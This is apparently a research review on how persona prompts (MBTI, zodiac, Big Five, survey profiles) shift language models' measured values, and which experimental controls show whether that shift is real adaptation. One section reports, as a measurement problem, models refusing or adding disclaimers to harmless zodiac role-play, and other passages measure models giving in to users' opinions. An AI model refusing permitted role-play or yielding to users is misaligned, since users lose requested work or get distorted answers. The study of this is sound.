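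The questionnaire results therefore can't be used to predict how a persona will affect a model's advice. It is less certain that personas have no consistent effect on advice. Having models write their own replies and asking people to judge the values in them would test this better than scoring fixed replies.

### Why the results differ

In several of these studies, assigned personas have little effect on models' concern about harm, fairness and other people's welfare, but more effect on their views on religion and how much they value power and stimulation. Training models to be helpful and harmless probably contributes to this difference. Lee and colleagues argue that rigid values are desirable when they concern harm, but make a model worse at representing people who disagree about tradition or authority.

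The amount of information in the persona matters too. A random age and occupation are weak clues to someone's values, a religion is a stronger one, and a value anchor specifies the values directly. Lee and colleagues used a short list of facts, leaving open whether a long life story or an extended conversation would have a stronger effect. Length alone may not help, since personas based on Tolkien's characters became less distinct as their chats went on.

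Models also differ in how they respond to personas. *The Alignment Floor* found almost no correlation (0.006) between a persona's effects on Claude and its effects on Nova, although the samples were too small to detect a moderate one. Results from Mixtral or GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to current models, and a result from one current model may not hold for another.

Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. A model will look rigid if they average over hundreds of random personas, and flexible if they test three chosen for their large effects. A persona can also change a model's self-reports more than its behavior. When Kovač and colleagues let the Tolkien characters give coins to beggars, the more benevolent ones gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in the best model.

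None of these studies assigned an MBTI type, an Enneagram type, a zodiac sign or a Tarot card. The closest comparison depends on the prompt. A type description that names a value, such as the ISTJ's "values tradition and duty" in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, is close to a value anchor. The label "Scorpio" alone is more like a name or a nationality, so its effect would depend on whether the model connects the Scorpio stereotype with the question.

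## How can a type persona distort a finding about value adaptation, and which controls would show it?

Researchers can change a model's value scores by giving it a persona, but the change is easy to misread when the persona is a personality type. Six errors are especially likely, and the model can look more or less adaptable than it is, depending on the error.

Many such errors arise before the experiment begins. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes how social scientists measure a vague concept. They define it precisely, build an instrument that fits the definition, and then take measurements. People who evaluate AI systems tend to go straight from the vague concept to the instrument. In a study of value adaptation, that would mean giving the model a type and a questionnaire and reporting whatever changed,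 without deciding whose values the model was supposed to move towards.

### Movement without a target

Suppose a questionnaire gives two scores, one for power and one for benevolence. Let *v*₀ be the model's scores without a persona, *v*ₚ its scores with one, and *t* the scores that the persona should have. Then

movement = |*v*ₚ − *v*₀|

gain = |*v*₀ − *t*| − |*v*ₚ − *t*|

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. If *v*₀ is (4, 4) and *v*ₚ is (5, 3), the movement is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. If the people whom the persona represents really score (5, 3), the model has landed on its target and the gain is also 1.41. If they score (3, 5), the model started 1.41 from its target and finished 2.83 away, so the gain is −1.41.

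Gain can be positive or negative, but its size never exceeds the movement. Movement therefore limits how much a model can have adapted but doesn't show whether it adapted at all. Reporting movement as adaptation overstates the adaptation unless the model moves straight toward the target without passing it.

With a target, researchers can also see what kind of error remains. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) divides it into miscalibration (going too far or not far enough in the intended direction) and side effects (changes in other directions). Suppose the target for power and benevolence is (5, 3) and the persona takes the model from (4, 4) to (5, 4). Power has reached its target, but benevolence hasn't changed. The model has moved half of the way in the intended direction and the same distance sideways, so it is 0.41 closer to the target,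 out of a possible 1.41.

Chang and colleagues used this method on requests to rewrite a text, for example to make it slightly harder to read without changing its formality. Side effects were large even in the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, where the unrequested change was typically 0.72 times the size of the total change. Telling models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. An ESTJ persona may have side effects too, but nobody can identify them without knowing what ESTJs value.

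Researchers often don't specify which population their personas are meant to represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences. In 43% of the studies the personas represented an undifferentiated "general population", and 65% didn't discuss in their main text how representative the personas were. Comparisons with people are uncommon in AI evaluation generally. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline.

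The best control is to give the same questionnaire to real people of each type. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that starts from the claim researchers want to make and sets out the evidence it needs. The paper leaves out one kind of evidence, criterion validity (agreement with an established standard), because no such standard exists for the properties it covers, such as a model's awareness of its situation. But researchers who study values can use people's answers to a values questionnaire as the standard.

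The sample has to be large, though. If scores within a type have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three people will typically be off by about 0.6 points, and the average of 100 people by 0.1. A study with 100 people for each of the 16 MBTI types would need at least 1,600 participants, and more in practice because some types are rare.

Another option is to build the persona from measurements, so that the target is set before the prompt is written. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) started from average scores on 26 psychological scales and converted them into text. For example, a neuroticism score of 3.8 or more out of 5 produced a description of an anxious person.

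An easier option is to have people read only the type description and fill in the questionnaire as the person it describes. Comparing the model's answers with theirs measures how well the model follows the text. If the model's answers moved closer to theirs, that would be a legitimate finding about role-play, but it wouldn't show that the model had come closer to any real group.

Wedgwood and colleagues observed that value scores moved a lot for nationalities, with little gain. The same problem is still only inferred for personality types, since apparently nobody has compared the value scores of type personas with those of real people of the same types.

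### Value words in the description

The longest prompts by Besta and colleagues often describe the types by their values. The ISTJ description includes "You value traditions, rules, and order". The ESFJ considers tradition important and usually keeps to social norms, while the ENTP questions the status quo and the INFP is eager to make the world a better place.

If these prompts came before a Schwartz questionnaire, a model could score high on tradition as an ISTJ, low on tradition as an ENTP and high on universalism as an INFP just by matching words in the description to words in the questionnaire. This inflates measured adaptation, but only for the values that the description mentions.

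*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls this kind of problem instruction contamination. When a model describes how a highly conscientious person would organise their week, the description is mostly evidence that the model can follow an instruction.

To check for this, researchers can ask two people who don't know the hypothesis to mark every phrase in a description that names or paraphrases one of the ten Schwartz values. They can then test the model with three prompts: the full description, the marked phrases alone, and the description without them. If the marked phrases alone produce nearly all of the shift, the rest of the description contributed little.

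A shift that remains without the value words is more interesting because the model must have inferred it. A person who plans every project in detail and arrives early may well care about conformity, but the model has to make that connection itself. Researchers can then compare its inference with data about real people with these habits.

The value words appear in the published prompts, and Rozen and colleagues found that naming a value strongly affects a model's scores. But their prompts were not type descriptions, so the size of the effect for type descriptions is an inference.

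### Sixteen types but fewer personas

An evaluation with sixteen MBTI personas is narrower than one with sixteen unrelated personas, because the types share letters. If each letter shifts a value score by a fixed amount, four numbers determine how the scores of all sixteen types differ.

The prompts share text as well. In one version, Besta and colleagues give the model a sample answer for each letter. If every type with the same letter gets the same sample answer, the sixteen prompts are different combinations of only eight answers. The longer descriptions also share phrases and traits. At least four types (ENTJ, INTP, INFJ and INFP) prefer "deep, meaningful conversations over small talk". The INTJ and the INTP are both described as "not naturally in tune with" other people's emotions, and the ESTJ and the ESFJ both rely on past experience and proven methods.

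A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If *k* personas produce results with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent personas for estimating an average effect. With sixteen personas and a correlation of 0.2, that is 16/4, or only four. With a correlation of 0.5 it is fewer than two. Adding a second typology may not help much, since an ENTJ and an Enneagram Eight are both assertive people who take charge.

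Overlap makes a finding look more general and more certain than it is. Repeating each prompt many times adds to the false certainty if the researcher counts every answer as a separate case. Lin compares this with an experiment in which one person reads forty sentences, which yields forty observations but from only one person. The usual statistical corrections for such grouped data become unreliable with fewer than about twenty groups. A study that treats each type as a group falls below that number with the sixteen MBTI types, twelve zodiac signs or nine Enneagram types, but not with Tarot's 22 major arcana.

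Before running the model, researchers can have people rate the values implied by each description, then merge or drop descriptions with nearly identical ratings. After the run, they can estimate the effect of each MBTI letter from twelve of the sixteen types and use those estimates to predict the scores of the other four. If the predictions are accurate, the study should report four letter effects rather than sixteen type effects.

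The overlap in the published descriptions is an observed fact. How strongly it would correlate the value scores is unknown.

### Disclaimers that look like fixed values

A disclaimer like the one that GPT-3.5-Turbo added about Libras, in the example from Hou and colleagues, could spoil a test of value adaptation.

Suppose a model rates power at 2 without a persona. Asked to play a Scorpio, it rates power at 4 in 70 runs out of 100. In the other 30, it objects that zodiac signs don't determine values and gives its usual 2. The average is 3.4, so the researcher records a shift of 1.4 instead of 2. If the same model plays an ENTJ without objecting and rates power at 4 every time, its values will seem more resistant to astrology personas than to MBTI ones, even though its rating rose by 2 whenever it played either character.

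This error makes models look less adaptable, and it affects some typologies more than others. Leaving out the 30 runs would correct the average but hide that the model declined the role almost a third of the time. Researchers should report how often it declined and give the average with and without those runs. They should also read some of the answers, because a model can add a disclaimer and still answer in character.

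How much refusals matter depends on the model. Chang and colleagues removed refusals and other unusable answers before scoring. This was harmless for their main results because they lost at most six of 2,048 answers in any test. But they moved two models, o1-mini and o3-mini, to an appendix because these refused or left answers unfinished too often.

Lin describes a similar mistake in research on whether models can work out what other people know. GPT-4 failed one test when researchers asked directly whether a character knew something, but passed when they asked whether the character was more likely to know it or not. It had avoided giving a definite answer without near certainty, and the original scoring counted that caution as an inability to reason.

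To test whether the word "Scorpio" triggers the objections, researchers can give the model the same description with no label or with an invented one. They can also make clear that the Scorpio is a character in a story. If the shift then grows to its full size, the model's values were not rigid. Bean and colleagues recommend testing any software that extracts answers from a model's text. Here, a program that searches for a number may miss the objection around it. They also recommend testing background knowledge separately. A model that has never learned what a BaZi chart is supposed to mean can't adopt the character, however flexible its values are.

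Researchers have seen refusals and disclaimers about astrology in other steering tests. Nobody seems to have shown that researchers mistook these responses for rigid values in a published value study.

### A type tested with its own questionnaire

Besta and colleagues gave their agents a personality test, which is useful as a manipulation check, meaning a check that a prompt had its intended effect. Lin recommends such checks. The reasoning becomes circular when a researcher treats a pass as a discovery about the model. The prompt contains the sample answers, so a model could pass by giving similar answers to similar test items.

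Circularity makes a persona look more successful than it is. The Plastic Labs evaluation had a related problem because GPT-4o wrote both the example statements and the answer key. Both problems were observed directly.

The solution is to measure the outcome with an instrument written without the typology in mind. Lin advises against reusing well-known questionnaire items word for word, since models have probably seen them in training, and prefers scenarios in which the model must choose. Xiong, in *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas*, proposes combining validated surveys with behavioural tasks and measurements of the model's internal activity.

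A single independent test may not be enough, because it could be invalid too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and raises this problem for the whole field, where few if any benchmarks have been properly validated. It addresses the problem by comparing groups of tests to look for convergent and discriminant evidence.

For an ISTJ persona, researchers could measure both tradition and benevolence with a questionnaire, a set of dilemmas and the model's replies to users' requests. If the persona raised all three tradition scores but didn't change the benevolence scores, that would be good evidence of a change in tradition. If it raised only the two questionnaire scores, the change would probably be in how the model fills in questionnaires.

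### Differences between runs

Models answer differently from run to run, and researchers can mistake these differences for effects of the persona. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between personas:

reliability = persona variance / (persona variance + run variance / *n*)

where *n* is the number of runs that the researcher averages. Suppose the personas' true scores have a variance of 0.04 and single runs of the same persona have a variance of 0.16.

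| Runs averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual reliability range for established questionnaires in people. This example reaches that range with ten runs. Low reliability also hides real relationships, because a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The highest possible correlation here is 0.45 with one run and 0.91 with twenty.

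Noise can also produce apparent persona effects. A run variance of 0.16 is a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If sixteen types had no effect and each got a single run, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 1.4 points on average. With twenty runs each, the gap would be about 0.3. A researcher who compares sixteen types with the baseline on ten values makes 160 comparisons, and about eight will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Lin therefore recommends choosing a few main comparisons in advance, correcting them for multiple testing and labelling the rest as exploratory.

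The right number of runs depends on how much the model's scores vary between runs. Lin suggests adding runs until the 95% confidence interval is narrow enough, for example 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.4, that takes about sixteen runs.

Neither repeating the same prompt nor setting the model's temperature to 0 removes the effect of the prompt's wording. In an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025) that Lin describes, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Suppose different wordings of the same persona add a variance of 0.04 to the example above. With one wording, twenty runs give a reliability of 0.45, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.50. Five wordings with twenty runs each give a reliability of 0.81.

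Noise can therefore make a model seem more adaptable than it is or hide a real effect. It is the best documented of these problems and probably explains some of the differences between the twelve zodiac agents on Hacker News.

### A worked design

Researchers can combine most of these controls in one experiment by separating the type label from the type description. Big Five prompts already have similar separable parts. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a prompt by Jiang and colleagues with three parts: the trait's name, a list of keywords and a longer description of the person.

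The figures below are invented. They show one model's average score for tradition, on a scale of 1 to 6, over twenty runs of each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Prompt | Tradition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.0 | – |
| "ESTJ" alone | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| ESTJ description alone | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| "ESTJ" with ESTJ description | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| "INTJ" with ESTJ description | 4.3 | +1.3 |
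| "ESTJ" with INTJ description | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| "Type Q7" alone | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "Type Q7" with ESTJ description | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| ESTJ description without value words | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| "You value tradition" | 5.1 | +2.1 |

With twenty runs, two averages have to differ by about 0.25 before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The label alone changes the score by at least that much. "Type Q7", which comes from an invented typology, doesn't change the score, which suggests that the model has learned something about ESTJs in particular. Researchers should give the invented type a meaningless name, because even an ordinary word can suggest a character, as the Chinese name for Virgo does.

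Once the model has the description, the label hardly matters. The four prompts with the full ESTJ description score between 4.3 and 4.5, whether the label is right, wrong, invented or missing. If the score had changed with the label, the model would have been relying on what it learned in training rather than the description.

The description's value words account for almost two thirds of its effect, since removing them reduces the change from 1.4 to 0.5. Stating the value directly has a larger effect than any type prompt, which suggests that a researcher who only wants to change the model's tradition score doesn't need the typology.

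None of this shows whether the model has come closer to real ESTJs. Suppose real ESTJs average 3.3 on tradition. The model was 0.3 away with no persona, 1.2 away with the label and description (a gain of −0.9), and 0.1 away with the label alone (a gain of +0.2). The prompt with the larger effect made the model represent ESTJs less accurately, but researchers who measured only movement would have recommended it.

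Researchers can extend the design to all sixteen types by randomly shuffling the labels among the descriptions. If the descriptions keep the same order on tradition, the order comes from the descriptions.

Researchers can also shuffle the targets, so that each persona is compared with the targets of other types. Any human persona might bring a model closer to people in general by making it sound less like an assistant, and this would count as a gain for every type. If, for example, the average gain is 0.20 towards each type's own target and 0.17 towards the targets of other types, only 0.03 of the gain is specific to the type. Zheng and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they shuffled the birthdays for their BaZi system. A shuffle can show that the correct pairing matters, but researchers still have to find out why. In that study, the models may have recognised the celebrities.

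| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The real label changes scores and an invented one doesn't | The model has learned a stereotype for that label |
| The description has the same effect under any label | The model is following the text |
| The effect mostly disappears without the value words | The model is largely repeating its prompt |
| A stated value changes scores but a description without value words doesn't | The model can change its expressed values on request, but doesn't infer them from character |
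| The gain is clearly larger towards a type's own target than towards others | The model's values have come closer to those of real people of that type |

This design still has two problems. The prompts differ in length, so the condition without a persona should include neutral text about as long as the description. The model may also infer more than the prompt states. In Lin's example, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 infers that the whole market has changed. Similarly, a model given the label "ESTJ" may answer as an older American manager, with the values it associates with that age, country and job. Researchers can limit this by giving every persona the same age, sex, country and occupation, though these details may themselves influence the answers.

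### What to publish

Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for persona studies. It covers the task, the population the personas represent, the data source, the realism of the setting, reproducibility, and how far the results generalise. The population item is the hardest to complete for a type persona. A researcher would have to state whether a Scorpio persona represents people born under Scorpio, people who believe in astrology, or nobody, and each answer allows different conclusions.

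The item on realism is also useful. In 60% of the reviewed studies, the models worked in artificial settings that were unlikely to reflect normal use. A chatbot user may well mention being a Scorpio, but will rarely then ask forty questions about the chatbot's values.

Most of the 63 studies linked to code or other material, but some repositories contained only sample personas. Researchers who use type personas need to publish every description in full, since one phrase about tradition may explain a result.

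The checklist includes a comparison with baselines, but has no item on circular tests, value words or the number of runs. Lin's workflow fills some of these gaps by having researchers record the exact prompts, raw answers, model version and date, and explain what they counted as an independent case. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. Researchers whose study has no human targets could still follow that advice by stating that they measured movement and leaving "adaptation" out of the title.

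## Would personas built from validated traits or values do better?

A researcher who can't find out what ESTJs value could build a persona from Big Five scores instead. Psychologists have measured how these traits relate to Schwartz values in tens of thousands of people, which gives a rough target for the values a trait persona should express. But the target is too rough to determine one person's values, and personality tests that work on people often fail on models. Personas built from a real person's survey answers are more promising, mainly because the persona's answers can be checked against that person's other answers.

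### What traits reveal about values

Big Five tests, unlike star signs, have norms, meaning known averages and spreads of scores in a population. A researcher can therefore define "highly agreeable" as more agreeable than 84% of people, and can give a set of personas the same mix of traits as a real population.

The links to values come from *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, 2015), which combined 60 studies from 13 countries. Of the 50 possible links between five traits and ten values, 18 held up across the studies. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error, so they are larger than the correlations between actual test scores.

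| Trait | Values rated higher | Values rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Self-direction (0.52), stimulation (0.36), universalism (0.33) | Tradition (−0.31), conformity (−0.27), security (−0.24) |
| Agreeableness | Benevolence (0.61), universalism (0.39), conformity (0.26), tradition (0.22) | Power (−0.42) |
| Extraversion | Stimulation (0.36), power (0.31), achievement (0.31), hedonism (0.20) | None |
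| Conscientiousness | Security (0.37), conformity (0.27), achievement (0.17) | None |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | None | None |

As expected, open people tend to value new ideas, agreeable people tend to value helping others, and the correlations mostly rise and fall smoothly around Schwartz's circle. But even the strongest link, between agreeableness and benevolence, has a correlation of only 0.45 between actual scores, so one explains about 20% of the variation in the other. If the scores follow bell curves, about 31% of people who are one standard deviation above average in agreeableness value benevolence less than the average person does, and at least 37% of people equally high in extraversion value power less than the average person does.

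Parks-Leduc and colleagues expected links of this size, since a person can value creativity without being creative.

The Big Five's advantage over MBTI may also be smaller for values than for life outcomes, where much of it came from neuroticism, the one trait with no reliable link to values. Trait scores should still predict values better than MBTI letters do. Thinking–feeling, the MBTI scale closest to agreeableness, correlates with it at only 0.42. Agreeableness correlates with benevolence at 0.61. If agreeableness is the only thing that connects thinking–feeling to benevolence, the scale will correlate with benevolence at about 0.26 (0.42 × 0.61), and the T or F letter at about 0.20. The letter would then explain 4% of the variation in benevolence, compared with 37% for agreeableness on the same corrected basis.

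The correlations also indicate how far a persona should shift a model's scores. People two standard deviations above average in agreeableness should average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on benevolence (2 × the correlation of 0.45), so a model that raises the score by three standard deviations has exaggerated the effect. A persona who is unusual only in being anxious should have roughly average values, so a large shift in values would suggest that the model is reproducing a stereotype. These are averages for people with the same trait score, and an individual could be far from them.

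The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes behaviour as well as values. One security item includes the phrase "avoids anything that might endanger her safety", which could also appear in a description of a cautious person's traits. Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that ten of 15 expected links between traits and values were stronger with this questionnaire than with an older one that asks about values directly. A trait description may therefore share wording with the test, as type descriptions do.

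### Do personality tests work on models?

A trait score is meaningful in people because their answers to different questions are consistently related. For example, someone who enjoys parties is usually talkative too. Models may not show the same pattern. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sühr and colleagues (2025) in which personality tests failed checks for measurement invariance when models took them. A test is invariant here if each question reflects the same trait to the same degree in models as in people. Without invariance, a model's score of 4 on extraversion doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

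Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, looked for the human pattern in simulated people by repeating a 2004 study that supports HEXACO, a six-trait model that includes honesty-humility alongside traits similar to the Big Five. In the original study, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. In the new one, GPT-4 wrote 310 short biographies, with occupations in roughly the same proportions as the census of England and Wales, then rated itself on the adjectives while playing each character.

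Six factors did not describe the answers well. Only three of the six groups of adjectives held together, and these resembled dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness. Mercer and colleagues preferred ten factors because that solution had the highest average internal consistency. It split emotionality into separate factors for gender, sentimentality and anxiety. Some of the consistency figures for six factors are negative, which usually means that a scale mixes opposites such as "messy" and "overneat" without reversing the scores for one of them. If that happened here, six factors may fit better than the figures suggest.

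The factors also depended on the biographies. In a second set of characters, honesty did not appear as a factor. Mercer and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 had given these characters only mild flaws, such as "bad time management". Ratings for "dishonest" and 43 other adjectives did not vary between the characters. Researchers could easily mistake a gap in the biographies for a fact about the model's idea of personality.

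However, each character's personality was fairly consistent across tests. Scores from the adjectives agreed with scores from a separate 100-item HEXACO questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.77 on GPT-4. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questionnaire as the same characters, the average was 0.75. With Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, it was 0.22. A capable model can therefore keep characters recognisable across questionnaires even if the characters' traits don't group together as they do in people.

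Scores also change with the order of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models questionnaires on the Big Five and on darker traits such as narcissism. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders, at temperature 0 to minimise random variation. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions added more variation in the larger models, and letting models reason before they answered usually increased it too. Questions rewritten to suit a language model were no steadier than the originals. Steadiness also depended on the persona, with a Buddhist monk giving steadier answers than the default assistant and a persona with schizophrenia giving less steady ones.

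The figure of 0.3 is less alarming if it describes single answers, as the method suggests. The Big Five questionnaire has about nine questions per trait, so if the errors were independent, a trait's average would vary by only about 0.1. But the errors may not be independent, because the models could see their earlier answers and one unusual answer near the start could influence many later ones.

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025). Tosato and colleagues report that an earlier version of this research found scores as reliable as people's, but only with specific prompts. According to Mercer and colleagues, it also found that fine-tuning made the personality structure more stable. These findings are compatible with the instability Tosato and colleagues found,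 because they deliberately varied conditions that a reliable measurement would hold fixed. A researcher who always uses the same prompt with a large, fine-tuned model may get dependable scores. Those scores are less informative about a chatbot whose users phrase their questions in many ways.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Even a reliable score is of limited use if it doesn't predict what the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested their behaviour. The models played a card game that rewards or punishes risk, matched social groups with positive or negative words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them.

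About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone should make about 5% significant, so the scores were probably not pure noise. But 52% of the significant links went in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Assigning a trait persona didn't solve the problem. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but hardly changed how often they gave in to the user (0.03). Researchers using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the persona worked.

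Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the models may not be at fault. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team includes most of the same researchers, therefore compared Big Five questions with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about a particular action. Models rated whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether they were cautious in general. Eleven models answered the questions and did the tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

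| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Across these three tasks, the average correlation in the same conversation was 0.40, which is similar to results for people. For the Big Five, the highest correlation was 0.07, and every confidence interval included zero. On the fourth task, social bias, the correlation was negative in both settings. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers.

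The figures for a single conversation are high partly because the questionnaire influences the model. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so the questions work as a weak instruction. This explains why the link for giving in to others vanished when the task took place in a new conversation. Overall, the link stayed clearly positive only for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

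Another reason these results are hard to compare with results for people is that most of the experiments compared runs of the same model that differed in temperature, random seed and system prompt. Trait correlations in people come from lasting differences between individuals. Accidental differences between runs may predict nothing even if lasting differences would predict a lot.

Personas should create more lasting differences. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 30 and found that they made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of comparisons. But the personas did not produce a clear link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that lacked one, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The persona tests used only the questions about specific actions, so they don't show how well Big Five scores predict the behaviour of different personas.

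Mercer and colleagues describe an experiment by Muhua Huang and colleagues that used Big Five personas. Some came from real people's questionnaires and others from published averages and correlations, and both kinds gave similar results. The personas matched people well on personality tests and in risk-taking, but not in their choices on ethical dilemmas, which matter most for research on values.

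Most of the favourable studies keep the prompt fixed and compare one set of a persona's answers with another, while the unfavourable ones change the prompt or measure behaviour. A study of value adaptation that uses trait personas should therefore test behaviour in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the model's questionnaire answers.

### Personas from people's own answers

Researchers can also leave out traits and describe a real person's opinions. *MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) assembles more than 200,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the American General Social Survey. Its prompts use up to 33 details about a person. In one example, the model must answer as a 32-year-old Indian woman who wants to make her parents proud, opposes the death penalty and would not like heavy drinkers as neighbours.

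The models then answered questions from existing benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Personas raised GPT-5's average score from 0.800 to 0.865 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.900 to 0.788. All four models' scores without a persona are exact multiples of 0.1, as they would be if each model had answered only ten questions. If so, one question could account for differences of about this size.

A lower score also doesn't show that a persona is inaccurate, because real people believe some of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. When asked what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, a Kenyan persona answered that nothing in particular would happen. To judge whether the persona imitated the Kenyan respondent well, the researchers would need that respondent's own answer. Tehenan and colleagues report no comparison with answers they had left out of the prompt, so they measured how personas change benchmark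 scores, not how closely the personas resemble the respondents.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, did compare models with people. They took respondents' answers to World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion and authority, and rewrote each answer as a short description. Twelve models then answered other questions from the survey as these respondents. For each of ten countries, the researchers averaged the models' answers and compared the result with the country's real average.

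In most combinations of model and country, these value personas gave smaller errors than naming the country or listing details such as age and education. The biggest improvements were for countries such as Ghana, which models otherwise predict poorly. Written descriptions also worked better than giving the model the person's raw survey answers. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made little difference, which suggests that the descriptions already contained most of the useful information that nationality provides.

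The comparison favours value personas in two ways. They include data from the population the model has to predict, whereas a country's name includes none. Some test questions also closely resemble what the descriptions say. If a description says someone is religious, the model can easily guess how often they attend services. Comparing the results with a simple statistical prediction from the same answers would show how much the language model contributes.

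The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this by changing the probability *p*ₖ of each answer to

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) · exp(*βr*ₖ)

where *r*ₖ is the answer's number on the scale. A *T* above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and *β* keeps the average answer unchanged. They chose *T* using human answers to other questions, and the corrected spread was much closer to the real one. They caution that accurate averages for a country do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

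### Predicting one person's answers

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individuals using World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in Britain and the United States, and set aside 848 of these people for the final test. A small value model calculates a profile of 32 numbers from about 130 of a person's answers. A second network uses the profile to change the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, which then chooses between a statement such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite.

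The researchers compared the choices with the person's real answers to questions the system had not seen. They used an average profile and another person's profile as controls. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Own profile | Average profile | Someone else's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama steered with the profile | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama with the person's answers in the prompt | 62.3 | – | 60.4 |
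| Value model without Llama | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 |

Using a person's own profile improved results by only 2.3 points over using someone else's. On statements that divided people more evenly, the gap was 3.6 points with steering and 4.6 with the answers in the prompt. Because the comparison was with someone else's profile, this is good evidence that the model adapted to individuals.

The value model did far better without Llama. Even with no information about the person, it beat the steered Llama by almost eight points. The survey answers therefore contained much more information than Llama used. Xu and colleagues tested only Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model may lose less of that information. But anyone who only wants to predict survey answers should first try a model built for that purpose.

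Putting a person's answers in the prompt can also make the model recite them when it writes freely. Xu and colleagues gave Llama the answers of Americans who had rated general beliefs, such as how safe the world is, and asked it for opinions on medicine, science and risk. Llama recited the beliefs in 77.6% of its texts, often drifting off topic, compared with 0.9% when it used a learned profile. The learned profile also brought its opinions slightly closer to those of the real people than an average profile did, by 1.2 points.

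A long questionnaire may not be necessary. Xu and colleagues' system chose the most informative question at each step and stopped when further questions were unlikely to add much. On the World Values Survey, it asked roughly eight of the 131 questions and achieved about 94% of the improvement that the full set gave. A chatbot could ask a willing user eight questions, which takes little longer than asking for an MBTI type.

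The gains were uneven, though. On the American survey, steering helped most when a person held a minority view, but made the model 3.7 points less accurate when the person agreed with the majority. Xu and colleagues note that they tested only survey answers and written opinions, and they leave open whether a profile would help a model predict what someone would do in a concrete dilemma.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

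A simulated population can match people's average answers and still combine those answers unrealistically. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' beliefs were much more tightly linked than the real people's, so a persona's view on one issue predicted its other views better than a real person's did.

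Personal details such as age and education explained much more of these links in models than in people. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and missed smaller ones. A simulated population may therefore have plenty of consistent liberals and conservatives but too few people with mixed views.

These personas were demographic, so the result doesn't show that personas built from survey answers have the same fault. The fault may be weaker in them, because a real person's answers can include an unusual combination, such as strong religious belief with liberal views on divorce. But the model still has to fill in the opinions the survey didn't cover, and could make them too consistent with the ones it was given. The correction by Abels and colleagues might not help, since it adjusts the spread of answers to each question separately.

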